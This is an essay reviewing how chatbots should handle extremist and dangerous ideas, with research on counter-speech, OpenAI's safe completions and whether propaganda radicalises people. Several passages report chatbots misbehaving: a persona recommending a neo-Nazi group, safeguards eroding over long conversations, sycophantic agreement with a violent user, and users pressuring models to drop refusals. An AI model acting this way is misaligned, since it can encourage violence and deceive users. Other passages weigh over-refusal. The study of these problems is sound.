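Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, challenges this evidence. The Islamic State persona was apparently satire or an edgy joke. Hall also pointed to the popularity of "sex-chatbots" as a warning, but demand for artificial romance is weak evidence of demand for artificial terrorists. Chail had mental health problems and saw himself as a Sith assassin from *Star Wars*. As of December 2025, his was the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped someone radicalise towards political violence, although a French case then before the courts appeared similar. Attackers in several other cases had used AI, but for operational help in planning violence.

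Allen still takes the warning seriously, because terrorists adapt quickly to new technology. When he talked to a persona based on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, it recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group as a place to start. But users currently have to seek out such personas, and Allen doubts that terrorists could yet run them on a large scale.

Hall suggested that Parliament might need to create an offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. This would cover chatbots built to recruit extremists, but not a general chatbot that explains Islamic State's doctrine. Chail's chatbot allegedly indulged his fantasy, which is a reason to train chatbots not to encourage violent plans, but not much reason to stop them from explaining doctrine.

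### History books and scripture

If speech is wrong whenever it might inspire violence, then so are many books. People have killed in the name of scripture, and a history of Nazi Germany could inspire a reader to violence. Howard acknowledges that the simple argument for a ban "proves too much", and discusses a couple who watched the film *Natural Born Killers* in 1995 and then shot two strangers. One victim died, and the other sued the director and the production company without success.

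Howard distinguishes violent films from hate speech by their value. He argues that free expression matters because it helps people to reason and make moral judgements, which even a Batman film can do but calling a minority "cockroaches" does not. He doesn't think it is enough to say that film-makers don't intend any violence, because people can also do wrong through recklessness. He also doubts that the difference lies in how predictable the violence is, since hate speech often does harm by contributing to a hostile atmosphere, and violent films could do the same.

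This answer can also protect scripture and history books. Believers use scripture to work out how to live, and readers use history to understand how atrocities happen. These benefits justify the small risk of misuse. The answer would probably protect the philosophical case for extinction too.

A manifesto is a harder case because the same text can be useful to both a historian and a recruiter. Its author will also call it political speech, which many Americans consider the most important kind to protect. Howard is inclined to reply that speech in favour of destroying liberal democracy has little to do with the interests that justify free speech. Mill would have objected that people understand the case for democracy better when they hear it attacked. A developer could avoid part of this dispute by considering what the user wants to do with the text. For example, its chatbot could analyse an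 old manifesto for anyone who asks but decline to write a new one.

### Censors who misjudge

Restricting ideas requires someone to decide which ones are dangerous, and governments have a poor record of doing so. The Dangerous Speech Project reports that states often misuse laws against hateful speech to silence journalists, dissenters and minorities. In 2018, its recent examples included Hungary, India and Rwanda, where Mugesera gave his speech.

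Some supporters of bans reply that people trust governments to set taxes, even though governments make mistakes about taxes too. Howard thinks speech is different, because citizens can campaign against a bad tax. But if a socialist government passed a law classing support for free markets as hate speech against the poor, anyone who protested against the law too passionately could be prosecuted under it.

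A company's mistakes are easier to correct, at least while its competitors follow different rules. Advocates of restriction can also point out that answering every request can be a mistake too, since some answers may help get people killed. But the record of misuse is a good reason to keep any restriction narrow. A company that refuses only to write new propaganda for violence has fewer doctrines to judge, though it will still sometimes mistake an angry campaign leaflet for a call for violence.

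## The case for answering while arguing back

A developer can also train a chatbot to explain a dangerous idea accurately, give the best objections to it and pay attention to who is asking. Supporters of this approach agree with Mill that adults should be able to hear the idea, and with Howard that persuasion can endanger third parties. They think a good reply can reduce the danger without hiding the idea.

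For the user who wants the best case for human extinction, the chatbot would set out the premises as a defender would. It would then point out that if missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists, it would be wrong to create a blissful life that contained a single pinprick, because the pinprick is a harm and nobody would miss the bliss. It would add that many people find this conclusion absurd, and that the argument does not imply that anyone should end an existing life. If the user had written about wanting to die, the chatbot would respond to that first.

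A chatbot can explain an idea without trying to persuade people of it. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. A model that declines to write an extremist group's recruiting leaflet can still tell the user what the group believes and why its critics think it is wrong.

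### Who has a duty to argue back

Many Americans agree with the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis that the remedy for dangerous speech is "more speech", but this leaves open who should speak. In *Terror, Hate and the Demands of Counter-Speech* (2019), Howard argues that everyone has a duty to answer dangerous speech, because everyone has an ordinary duty to rescue people from harm when the burden is reasonable.

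Suppose a woman is persuading a man to murder someone, and a bystander can prevent the murder only by talking him out of it. Howard thinks the bystander must try, for the same reason he would have to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Talking is also easier to justify than most ways of stopping an attacker, because it doesn't injure anyone.

Usually, though, the listener has not decided to attack anyone, and no particular victim needs rescuing. Howard replies that people who ought to save swimmers from a dangerous current also ought to put up warning signs. It is probably easier to change someone's mind before they have committed to a plot.

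People should do more when the threatened harm is worse or more likely. Both are hard to judge, so Howard leaves individuals some discretion over when and how they speak up. Nobody has to make unreasonable sacrifices, such as taking a serious risk of being killed. The targets of hate speech already suffer intimidation, so they reach the limit of what morality can demand sooner than a bystander would. If other people do nothing, those who are willing may have to do more than their fair share, up to the same limit.

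The people who train a chatbot can have duties even if the chatbot itself can't. They can't easily excuse themselves by saying that arguing back is too burdensome, since a chatbot can argue with a furious extremist without exposing any employee to abuse. Under Howard's theory, they can also combine counter-speech with restriction, because he thinks a country can ban some dangerous speech and still need citizens to argue against it.

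It is harder to say whether arguing back works. Howard thinks there is no duty to engage in counter-speech that will predictably fail, and that counter-speech is wrong when it will probably increase the danger. He cites a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which corrections sometimes strengthened false beliefs, although later research questioned how often this happens.

Howard also draws on research suggesting that people are more open to correction from someone they didn't expect to disagree with them. A conservative Muslim who fiercely criticises the West, for example, may be well placed to argue against Islamic State. Other psychologists think moral judgements come mainly from intuition. If so, a film or a new friend could do more to change someone's mind than a logical argument. A chatbot can produce endless arguments, but it can't change someone's views about gay people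 the way having a gay cousin might. Experiments have found that conversations with AI can change some people's beliefs, but a user who thinks technology companies are part of a conspiracy may not trust a company's chatbot.

### Counter Conversations

ISD has tried arguing back with real people. After a 2015 pilot that contacted about 150 extremists, it ran a larger programme on Facebook, with funding from the company. *Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) describes how researchers began with more than 42,000 users who had commented on public pages linked to the extreme right or Islamism. Software narrowed these to about 7,000 who appeared to use violent or dehumanising language. Staff reviewed 1,600 of them by hand and selected 814 who showed signs of radicalisation.

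Former extremists, survivors of extremist violence and professional counsellors then sent private messages to 569 of the 814, as many as they had time for. They stopped writing to anyone who ignored two messages.

| Stage | People | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 569 | 100% |
| Replied | 112 | 20% |
| Had a conversation of five or more exchanges | 76 | 13% |
| Showed a sign of possible benefit | 8 | 1.4% |

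One in five people replied, which is fairly impressive for messages from strangers. The evidence that the conversations helped is much weaker. It included people saying that the conversation had changed or challenged their beliefs, suggesting that it had improved their behaviour online, and asking to continue by phone or in person. Of those who suggested they had changed their minds, two in five stopped posting extremist content on their Facebook walls, but that can only have been a few people, and they may have continued in private.

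Davey and colleagues describe no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the eight would have softened anyway. The programme did not measure offline behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the messages hardened the views of some people who reacted angrily or blocked the sender.

The results offer some hints about technique. The messenger with the longest and most promising conversations began by asking people about the extremist material they were sharing, then offered a mild opposing view. Messengers who argued more forcefully also got replies, but their conversations were less likely to show signs of benefit. Small talk about hobbies did worse than discussing extremism directly. Quick replies also seemed to keep people talking, which might favour chatbots, but the programme had only about ten messengers, so the effect of speed is hard to separate from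 the effect of skill.

The senders had to reveal that they were part of a counter-extremism programme if anyone asked. Seven people asked, of whom six then broke off contact and one carried on aggressively. The sample is tiny, but a chatbot that openly tries to change users' minds may also drive away those it most needs to reach. Concealing the aim would be manipulative. The problem is less serious when a user has asked about an idea, because objections are then a normal part of a good answer.

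There is little public evidence on other one-to-one programmes. ISD's *Dialogue & Deradicalisation* describes online conversations led by former extremists and survivors, whose experience is meant to make them credible. In the UK, the Home Office has said that more than 300 people completed its Channel programme and became less vulnerable to radicalisation. Davey and colleagues point out that the public can't see how the Home Office measured this or whether the improvement lasted.

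### Referring users to other people

Some users may need a counsellor more than a rebuttal. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, already helps OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refer users to crisis support when they seem at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. Its network has 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that ThroughLine is developing a similar service for people who show violent extremist tendencies.

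The service would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. ThroughLine was discussing it with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against violent extremism online that began after a gunman murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, argues that if a chatbot ends the conversation when someone discloses a crisis, nobody else learns of it and the person may get no support.

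Early reports made the project sound more certain than it was. Reuters wrote on 2 April that ChatGPT users "will be directed" to this support, but Free Malaysia Today (2026) carried a version on 13 April with the weaker "could be". ThroughLine was testing the technology in April but had not set a release date or decided whether the service would alert the authorities about dangerous users. The service does not appear to have launched by early December.

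That decision matters because people may stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that companies report only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, after a human has reviewed them. It would let companies decide how to respond to worrying conversations that aren't clearly illegal, and they could refer some users to 988, the US crisis line.

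### What safe completions achieved

OpenAI already trains its models to give something between a full answer and a refusal. The method used in GPT-5, which OpenAI calls "safe completions", scores the model's answer instead of judging the request.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model wrote each answer. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers to be safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They also found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. GPT-5 beat the older o3 by similar margins, although those two models differ in many other ways.

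The newer model's failures also tended to be less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But in the controlled test, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about wrongdoing. The researchers think these additional failures were probably minor.

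Some of the gain in helpfulness reflects how OpenAI defined it. On malicious prompts, the automated score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. That scale gives one point to a bare refusal and two to a reply that offers only safety advice, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusals.

These results suggest that a developer can replace many refusals with partial answers without making a model less safe. But the graders assessed the answers, not what readers believed afterwards, so the results are not evidence that arguing back works. A safe completion can also explain a violent group's doctrine in general terms without rebutting it.

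### Preaching and politics

A historian who asks a chatbot to summarise a manifesto doesn't need to be told that murder is wrong. Someone half convinced by it may find the lecture insulting and look for a chatbot that doesn't give one. In a collection of submissions published by the British Council (2020), BBC Media Action cites a report that concluded political counter-narratives don't work, partly because audiences often see them as "partial, dishonest and condescending". The same report found that informing people worked better than trying to persuade them. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, adds that people at risk of radicalisation often distrust governments and charities, and may listen more to ordinary members of their own communities.

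This evidence concerns campaigns aimed at people who had not asked for them. A chatbot can avoid some of the problem by matching its reply to the request. It could give historical context to the historian, and give the half-convinced user the two or three objections that the doctrine's defenders find hardest to answer. The second reply is still an attempt to persuade, but the user can check its claims.

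A more serious worry is that a company which argues millions of people out of their views exercises political power. Few people would mind if the views were neo-Nazi. But the company could use the same training against socialism or opposition to immigration, and many would consider that propaganda.

Refusals also influence politics, often less visibly than rebuttals do. The Oversight Board found that some models, when asked to criticise governments, refused in a very short reply with no explanation. A user can at least read a rebuttal and disagree with it. A developer could have its chatbot argue only against violence, dehumanisation and factual errors, and present several sides of ordinary political disputes.

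People will still disagree about where ordinary politics ends. The Christchurch Call's Elevate benchmark tests chatbots on conversations in which a user expresses a grievance that could lead towards violence. Mackenzie Rice, who works on the benchmark, told Jankowicz (*Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, 2026) that its human judges disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. A chatbot therefore fails if most judges fail it.

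### When the rebuttal disappears

A user can copy a chatbot's summary of a violent doctrine, delete the objections and post the rest. The chatbot has then written a clear and possibly improved case for violence. It could make this harder by putting each objection next to the claim it answers, but anyone willing to edit the text could still remove them.

The harm a recruiter can do by cutting the criticism out of a chatbot's answer depends on what remains. A neutral summary that says "the author believes" is poor propaganda, and he could usually find or write something better. A passionate defence of the doctrine followed by a paragraph of criticism is much more useful to him. The chatbot therefore has a reason to describe violent doctrines in its own plain words instead of imitating their advocates, even though this conveys less of their appeal.

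A chatbot can also stop rebutting the user as a conversation goes on. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, cite studies in which safeguards broke down over long conversations and sycophancy became more common. A chatbot might object firmly to a user's claim that his enemies deserve to die, soften after he calls it biased, and agree with him an hour later. Testing single answers would miss this, so the Elevate benchmark uses whole conversations with simulated users.

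Users can also pressure a chatbot into dropping a refusal. But a user who gets a manifesto this way has only gained a text, while one who wins a long argument with the chatbot may feel that he has defeated the best objections to his view.

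## Does exposure to extremist material radicalise individuals?

The effect of extremist material on the people who see it partly determines whether a chatbot should answer, refuse or argue back. Wolfowicz and colleagues published the fullest review of the evidence in 2022 through the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of social research. They screened nearly 48,000 records and found 53 usable studies, 49 observational and four experimental. They judged most of the studies to be of low quality.

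### What the surveys found

Most of the observational studies were one-time surveys that asked people what they had seen and what they believed or had done. The reviewers separated passive exposure to radical content online, such as coming across a video, from active exposure, such as looking for one.

| What the studies correlated | r | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive exposure and radical attitudes | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.31 | 9 |
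| Active exposure and radical attitudes | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 | 3 |
| Passive exposure and radical behaviour | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.33 | 4 |
| Active exposure and radical behaviour | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.36 | 5 |

These correlations are small, but they are much larger than the ones for media use in general. Radical attitudes had a correlation of 0.01 with watching television and 0.05 with time spent online. The correlation with attitudes was 0.28 for survey questions about passive exposure to radical content in particular, compared with 0.10 for questions about violent content of any kind. The figure of 0.24 is an average of nine estimates that differ by far more than chance would explain.

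Among the things people looked for, information about radical groups had the strongest link with radical attitudes (0.31) and beheading videos had the weakest (0.16). The link with beheading videos may be weaker because many people watch them out of curiosity. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which many viewers of ISIS beheading videos said they were curious or wanted to check that the videos existed. The study found a harm other than radicalisation. A year later, people who had watched at least part of a video were more distressed and more afraid of the future than people who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier distress and fear and for past exposure to violence.

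The figures for behaviour look the most worrying because risk factors usually correlate more strongly with attitudes than with behaviour, whereas exposure correlates about equally with both. The reviewers suggest that exposure might help turn existing attitudes into action, and that researchers should test this.

But the evidence on behaviour is limited. Of the four samples behind the figure for passive exposure, two measured general social media use rather than exposure to radical content. The other two gave a correlation of 0.17. The correlation also depends on how studies measure behaviour. Studies that compared terrorists with other people found a correlation of 0.13, while those that asked people to report their own political violence, most of it much less serious than terrorism, found 0.32.

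Other reviews also find a modest link. Farr, Evelo and Garry (2021), in *Terrorist Content on the Internet*, pooled 22 estimates and found a small but statistically significant association. Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2018) found only 11 suitable studies and called the evidence tentative. In their review, people who sought out violent radical material seemed more likely to engage in political violence than people who saw it passively.

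A more recent meta-analysis of 26 studies, covering 49,552 people under 26, put the correlation at 0.13, or less than 2% of the variance. This is about half the Campbell review's figure for passive exposure, although young people are often thought to be impressionable. The two reviews may not have counted the same kinds of exposure, so this comparison is rough.

### What people saw in the experiments

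The four experiments included 12 samples with 3,196 people in total. The average effect of exposure was g = 0.08. Only one of the 12 samples watched extremist propaganda, so this average is not an estimate of the propaganda's effect.

Shortland, Nader and colleagues recruited 1,112 Americans aged 18 to 26, most of them men, for that experiment (*Is Extreme in the Eye of the Beholder?*, 2020). The propaganda was a six-minute video in which an ISIS fighter, John Maguire, talked about encouraging lone attackers in Canada. It showed people firing weapons but nobody being hurt, because the researchers thought it would be unethical to show participants real killings.

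The researchers randomly assigned people to eight groups. One group saw no video and another saw only the video. The other six also read a page about the costs of extremism, either before or after watching. The page included an image of civilian suffering, of a religious leader denouncing the group, or of the death or arrest a recruit might face. Everyone then completed a 24-item questionnaire on "militant extremist mindset".

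The video had no consistent effect. In one analysis, people who saw only the video had less extreme scores than people who saw nothing, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed one unusual participant. The written messages did not reliably lower scores either, although the threat of death or arrest, shown after the video, seemed to weaken the link between hostility and extreme attitudes. People who had scored high on aggression beforehand gave more extreme answers in every analysis, but the study did not find that the video affected them more than others.

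Shortland and colleagues conclude that the person matters more than the material, but their experiment was not a strong test of the material's effect. Eight of the 24 questions were about God, heaven or divine power, so a devout pacifist would score higher than an atheist pacifist. More than half of the participants were Christians, whereas ISIS was trying to recruit Muslims and converts to Islam. The groups were also fairly small. If they were equal in size, each had 139 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.34 standard deviations. The review's average effect was 0.08, about a quarter of that, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

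Propaganda can also put people off. *The Interaction of Extremist Propaganda and Anger as Predictors of Violent Responses* reports an earlier experiment in which people with low or medium levels of aggression became more pro-social after seeing extremist propaganda. But that study measured violent thoughts in general, not support for political violence.

The clearest increase in support for violence came from young-adult fiction. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments on dystopian stories, with 272 adults and more than 700 people of college age. In the first, some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent* and watched scenes from the film, while others saw nothing. The researchers then asked whether violent protest and armed rebellion could be justified, and whether violence is sometimes necessary for justice.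 Both stories raised agreement by about eight percentage points, according to the researchers' article for Good Authority, a political science website.

The other two experiments tested which feature of the stories had this effect. Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no political message, did not significantly increase support for political violence. Real news reports and footage of the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014 also had little effect, although they showed police using tear gas and water cannon against crowds. The dystopian story again raised agreement by seven or eight points. Jones and Paris think that the story of ordinary people rebelling against a cruel elite made the difference.

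If Jones and Paris are right, a doctrine may be more persuasive as a story than as a news report or a summary, so a chatbot would have reason to explain a manifesto without dramatising it. But they asked participants whether rebellion can be justified, and someone who has just watched a film in which a tyrant forces children to fight to the death could reasonably say yes. Few participants would have been thinking of attacking anyone. Jones and Paris consider it highly unlikely that people would go into the streets and break things because of such fiction alone.

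### The effect on aggressive people

The review also reports a figure of 0.13 for people high in trait aggression, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25. This figure is an interaction, which measures how much the effect of exposure grows as trait aggression rises, not the effect of extremist propaganda on aggressive people. Participants in three of the four samples used to calculate it watched or read nothing more extreme than a political advertisement.

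Those three samples come from experiments that the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran before the 2010 US midterm elections. Each participant saw one of two versions of the same advertisement. In an article for Minnesota's Star Tribune, Kalmoe gives the example of a politician who promises to "work hard" for the economy in one version and to "fight hard" for it in the other. The violent metaphors increased support for political violence among aggressive people, especially young adults.

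It is surprising that such a small change in wording had any effect. The result suggests that some people respond to language that others barely notice, but it doesn't show that a manifesto would have a larger effect on them. The experiment with the ISIS video tested this more directly, and aggression made no clear difference to how people responded.

The average of 0.08 also combines different results. The fourth experiment gave people in the United States and Pakistan positive or negative news stories about political events. Its samples and those from the dystopian fiction experiments averaged 0.19, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.29. The samples that saw political advertisements or the ISIS video averaged −0.10. Wolfowicz and colleagues had to derive this second set of figures from regression models, and they suspect that doing so created part of the gap and made 0.08 an underestimate.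 But the two sets of people also saw different material. The higher figure comes from fiction and news, so it isn't evidence of whether terrorist propaganda works.

### Why the surveys and experiments disagree

On a common scale, the correlation in the surveys is about six times as large as the effect in the experiments. One explanation is that people who already hold radical views seek out extremist material. The reviewers think radicalisation may be as likely to lead to exposure as the reverse.

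Self-selection should matter less when people come across material by accident, which is common. In a survey of Belgian teenagers and young adults that Schumann and colleagues cite, only 3.8% had ever looked for radicalising material online, but about half had encountered it by chance. If self-selection explained everything, we might expect active exposure to have a much stronger link with radical attitudes than passive exposure does, but in the Campbell review the two links are nearly the same. However, accidental exposure isn't random. Someone who has extremist friends, or who spends time on forums where people post such material, will come across more of it.

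Traits such as low self-control may also explain part of the correlation, as may errors of memory. None of the studies in the review used a validated measure of exposure, and most relied on people to remember what they had seen. People remember more about subjects that interest them, so a committed extremist may recall a video that someone else saw and forgot. This difference in recall would produce a correlation between reported exposure and extremism even if extremists and other people had watched the same things.

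These explanations all imply that the surveys exaggerate the effect of exposure. But the experiments may understate it, because they test only a single viewing. Real users may discuss what they watch with people who agree, and gradually lose contact with anyone who doesn't. Reproducing this in an experiment with real propaganda would be unethical, because it would mean trying to radicalise people.

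Both kinds of study measure attitudes, so the difference between attitudes and acts can't explain the gap between 0.24 and the experimental result. But none of the experiments measured whether anyone later took part in violence, so there is no experimental figure to compare with the correlations of 0.23 and 0.28 for behaviour.

### Studies that follow people over time

A longitudinal study, which questions the same people more than once, can help to separate these explanations. If it measures attitudes at the start, researchers can compare people who began with similar views and see whether those with more exposure later became more extreme. The Campbell review found only two longitudinal studies. One adjusted for people's earlier beliefs and exposure to media violence, and found no remaining link between exposure to extremist material and later radical attitudes.

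A more recent study in Austria, *A narrow gateway from misogyny to the far right* (2024), had a similar result for far-right material. It surveyed 1,522 people, then 1,033 of them again. Contact with far-right content did not predict any of the study's measures of radicalisation. However, people who saw more sexist content had more contact with far-right content later. Exposure to sexist content was also related to the study's behavioural measures of far-right extremism, but not to the attitudinal ones.

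If this pattern is real, a filter that blocks openly far-right material could miss content that matters more. But it is hard to explain why sexist content would affect what people do without affecting what they think. A third of the participants also dropped out between the two surveys. If those who became most extreme were the least likely to return, the study would underestimate the effect of exposure.

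Longitudinal studies can test whether earlier attitudes explain a correlation between exposure and extremist views, but not whether some unmeasured event, such as losing a job or making an extremist friend, led to both the exposure and the change in views. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning exposure at random, but so far they have tested only brief exposure, not the months of viewing that people worry about most.

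The 2025 review *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* reports that very few longitudinal studies have looked at the medium- and long-term consequences of exposure to hate, and that researchers know little about how hate speech shapes extremist views. *Radicalization and the internet*, a review of 382 publications from 2000 to 2025, also finds that longitudinal and causal evidence is still lacking.

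### What terrorists and their supporters report

The apparently strongest evidence that propaganda matters comes from people who are already extremists. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness*, a study of ISIS videos, reports that 85% of people indicted in the United States for supporting ISIS said videos had played a part in their radicalisation. The videos very likely did contribute in at least some of these cases.

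But the figure describes only people who were indicted, and leaves out everyone who watched the same videos and did nothing. Suppose 100,000 people watched them and 85 later supported ISIS. Even if the videos were essential in all 85 cases, they would have led fewer than one viewer in 1,000 to support the group. To estimate the videos' effect, we would also need to know how many of the 85 would have supported ISIS without them.

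People may not be good judges of what changed their minds either. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe interviews with dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders who believed that the media had little effect on their own beliefs but a significant effect on other people's. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. A defendant may also have a reason to blame a video, since that makes him look less responsible.

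*Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* avoids some of these problems because it observed how Twitter users reacted at the time. It used machine learning to identify ISIS recruitment messages from 2015 and 2016 and measure the response of users who saw them. Messages about the material, spiritual and social benefits of joining increased online support for the group. Brutal videos reduced it, except among the group's most extreme supporters, who reacted positively.

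This result fits the idea that the same material can repel most people and encourage a few. It also suggests that the most shocking content isn't necessarily the most dangerous. A chatbot that refuses to describe an execution video but lists the friendships and sense of purpose that ISIS offers recruits could be refusing the less dangerous request. However, the users were not randomly assigned to see the messages, and endorsing a group on Twitter is very different from joining it.

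### Who finds extremist videos on YouTube

For several years, many people thought YouTube's recommendations were leading ordinary viewers towards extremism. On this theory, after someone watched a mildly political video, YouTube would suggest a more extreme one, then another, until he was watching white nationalists. If so, self-selection would not explain the surveys well, because the algorithm would be choosing the material.

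Chen and colleagues found that a small group of resentful users did most of the viewing of extremist channels on YouTube. Viewers often subscribed to the channels already or followed links from other websites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for extremist videos, and rarely followed the ones they saw. The data come from 2020, after YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2019, so they don't rule out that recommendations led people to extremist videos in earlier years.

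Real browsing records can't show what a user would have watched without the recommendations. To estimate this, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used bots, which are automated accounts, to imitate real users. Each bot first watched the videos in a real person's history, so that YouTube would treat it like that person. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others picked from the recommendations by a simple rule.

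On average, the bots that relied on the recommendations watched less partisan material than the bots that copied real people. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, although the homepage changed more slowly. Users' own preferences therefore seem to explain most of what they watched, at least since 2019.

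The study measured highly partisan content, most of which is not extremist. Neither study measured whether the videos changed anyone's mind. The studies show that people who watch extremist channels have usually chosen to, but the videos can still affect them. YouTube also makes it easy for a committed audience to keep watching, even if it rarely adds new people to it.

A chatbot user who asks for a defence of a violent doctrine has also chosen to seek it out, so he is more like a YouTube subscriber than someone who comes across a video by accident. He is more likely than the average person to hold extreme views already, but he may also be a student writing an essay. The YouTube studies don't show how a developer could distinguish an extremist from a student.

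### Can a philosophical argument change what people do?

None of this research tested anything like the argument for human extinction, which relies on reasoning and doesn't name an enemy. People often assume that students can accept a radical philosophical conclusion in class without changing how they behave. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this assumption by looking at what students had for lunch.

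*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, a 2020 study, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the other read one on giving to charity. Students could also watch a related video, and each group had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said about their diets.

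Before the class, 52% of the meat group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the figure was 45%, while the charity group's stayed at 52%. Opinions changed too. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also gave out food vouchers as a second test of behaviour, but few students used them and the researchers detected no effect.

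It was unclear whether the students had responded to the argument, the video or the discussion. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), 730 students read and discussed James Rachels's argument that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and that enjoying the taste of meat isn't one. Only half of them also watched a video with footage of factory farms. The share who considered factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the video and those who didn't.

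Researchers had purchase records for 113 of these students, and meat fell from 30% to 23% of everything they bought. That share stayed the same among 226 students who hadn't taken the class. Some of the drop may be due to the film rather than the argument. But together the two studies are good evidence that a class built around a philosophical argument can change what some people do.

Skipping a burger is a small sacrifice, legal and easy to reverse, and plenty of people would admire a student for doing it. The argument against eating meat is also an argument for people to stop doing harm. Someone persuaded by the argument for human extinction might decide not to have children, a much bigger sacrifice, and someone persuaded by a terrorist would have to overcome a strong reluctance to kill. We shouldn't assume that a class which reduces meat purchases by seven percentage points could change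 either of those decisions as much.

The results count against the claim that abstract arguments are harmless because nobody acts on them. If philosophy can make students better, a bad argument could in principle make some of them worse. But the students heard the argument in a class where they could question it, and many kept buying meat.

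## Has mass propaganda caused violence?

Researchers can't ethically run experiments to see whether propaganda makes people kill, so economists and political scientists have looked for natural experiments, in which an accident determines who is exposed to a message.

Suppose a radio station urges its listeners to attack a minority. Two villages are the same distance from the transmitter, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them. If the villages are otherwise alike and more people join the attacks in the village with reception, the broadcasts may be the reason. A single pair could differ by chance, so researchers compare hundreds of villages. They have to assume that hills affect violence only through the radio, and don't also keep out militias. They also have to assume that people without a signal heard less of the station.

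### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, and extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government. By late July soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu hardliners had set up a radio station, RTLM, in 1993. It broadcast pop music and gossip, and quickly became the most popular station in the country. It also called Tutsi "cockroaches" and described killing them as self-defence. An international tribunal later convicted its founders.

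Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used radio engineers' software to predict how much of each village could receive RTLM from its two transmitters. He compared each of 1,065 villages only with others in the same commune, a small administrative area, and adjusted for altitude and distance from the nearest transmitter. He measured participation by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted. Nationwide, there were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by other civilians.

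A village with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than a village with none. But few villages had close to full reception, and the average was about 19%. Based on actual reception, Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 9.9% of all participants. The station accounted for 29% of militia violence but only 6.5% of violence by other civilians.

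Reception of the broadcasts in a village seemed to increase militia violence in other villages up to 10 kilometres away, probably because militia members who heard them recruited or led others nearby. This effect accounted for about 16,000 additional militia participants, compared with 6,000 from reception in their own villages. Violence by other civilians didn't spread in this way.

Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no significant effect on prosecutions, which is evidence against the objection that villages with good radio reception differed in some other way. Courts might also have prosecuted people more readily in some places than in others, so Yanagizawa-Drott checked a household survey from 1999 and 2000. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, especially sons, which is consistent with the killers mostly targeting males.

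Full RTLM reception had about half as large an effect on violence where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. This may be partly because literate people could read opposing views in newspapers.

### What the killers said about the radio

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus disputes the popular view that Rwandans killed because they heard orders on the radio. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said the radio had not led them to take part in the genocide, and nobody named it as their most important reason. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, often by going from house to house.

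The timing also counts against a large effect. Most of the killing took place in the first month, but the most virulent broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. However, the tribunal produced transcripts of only 34 broadcasts, and only four of those are known to come from that first month, so RTLM may have aired worse material that nobody kept.

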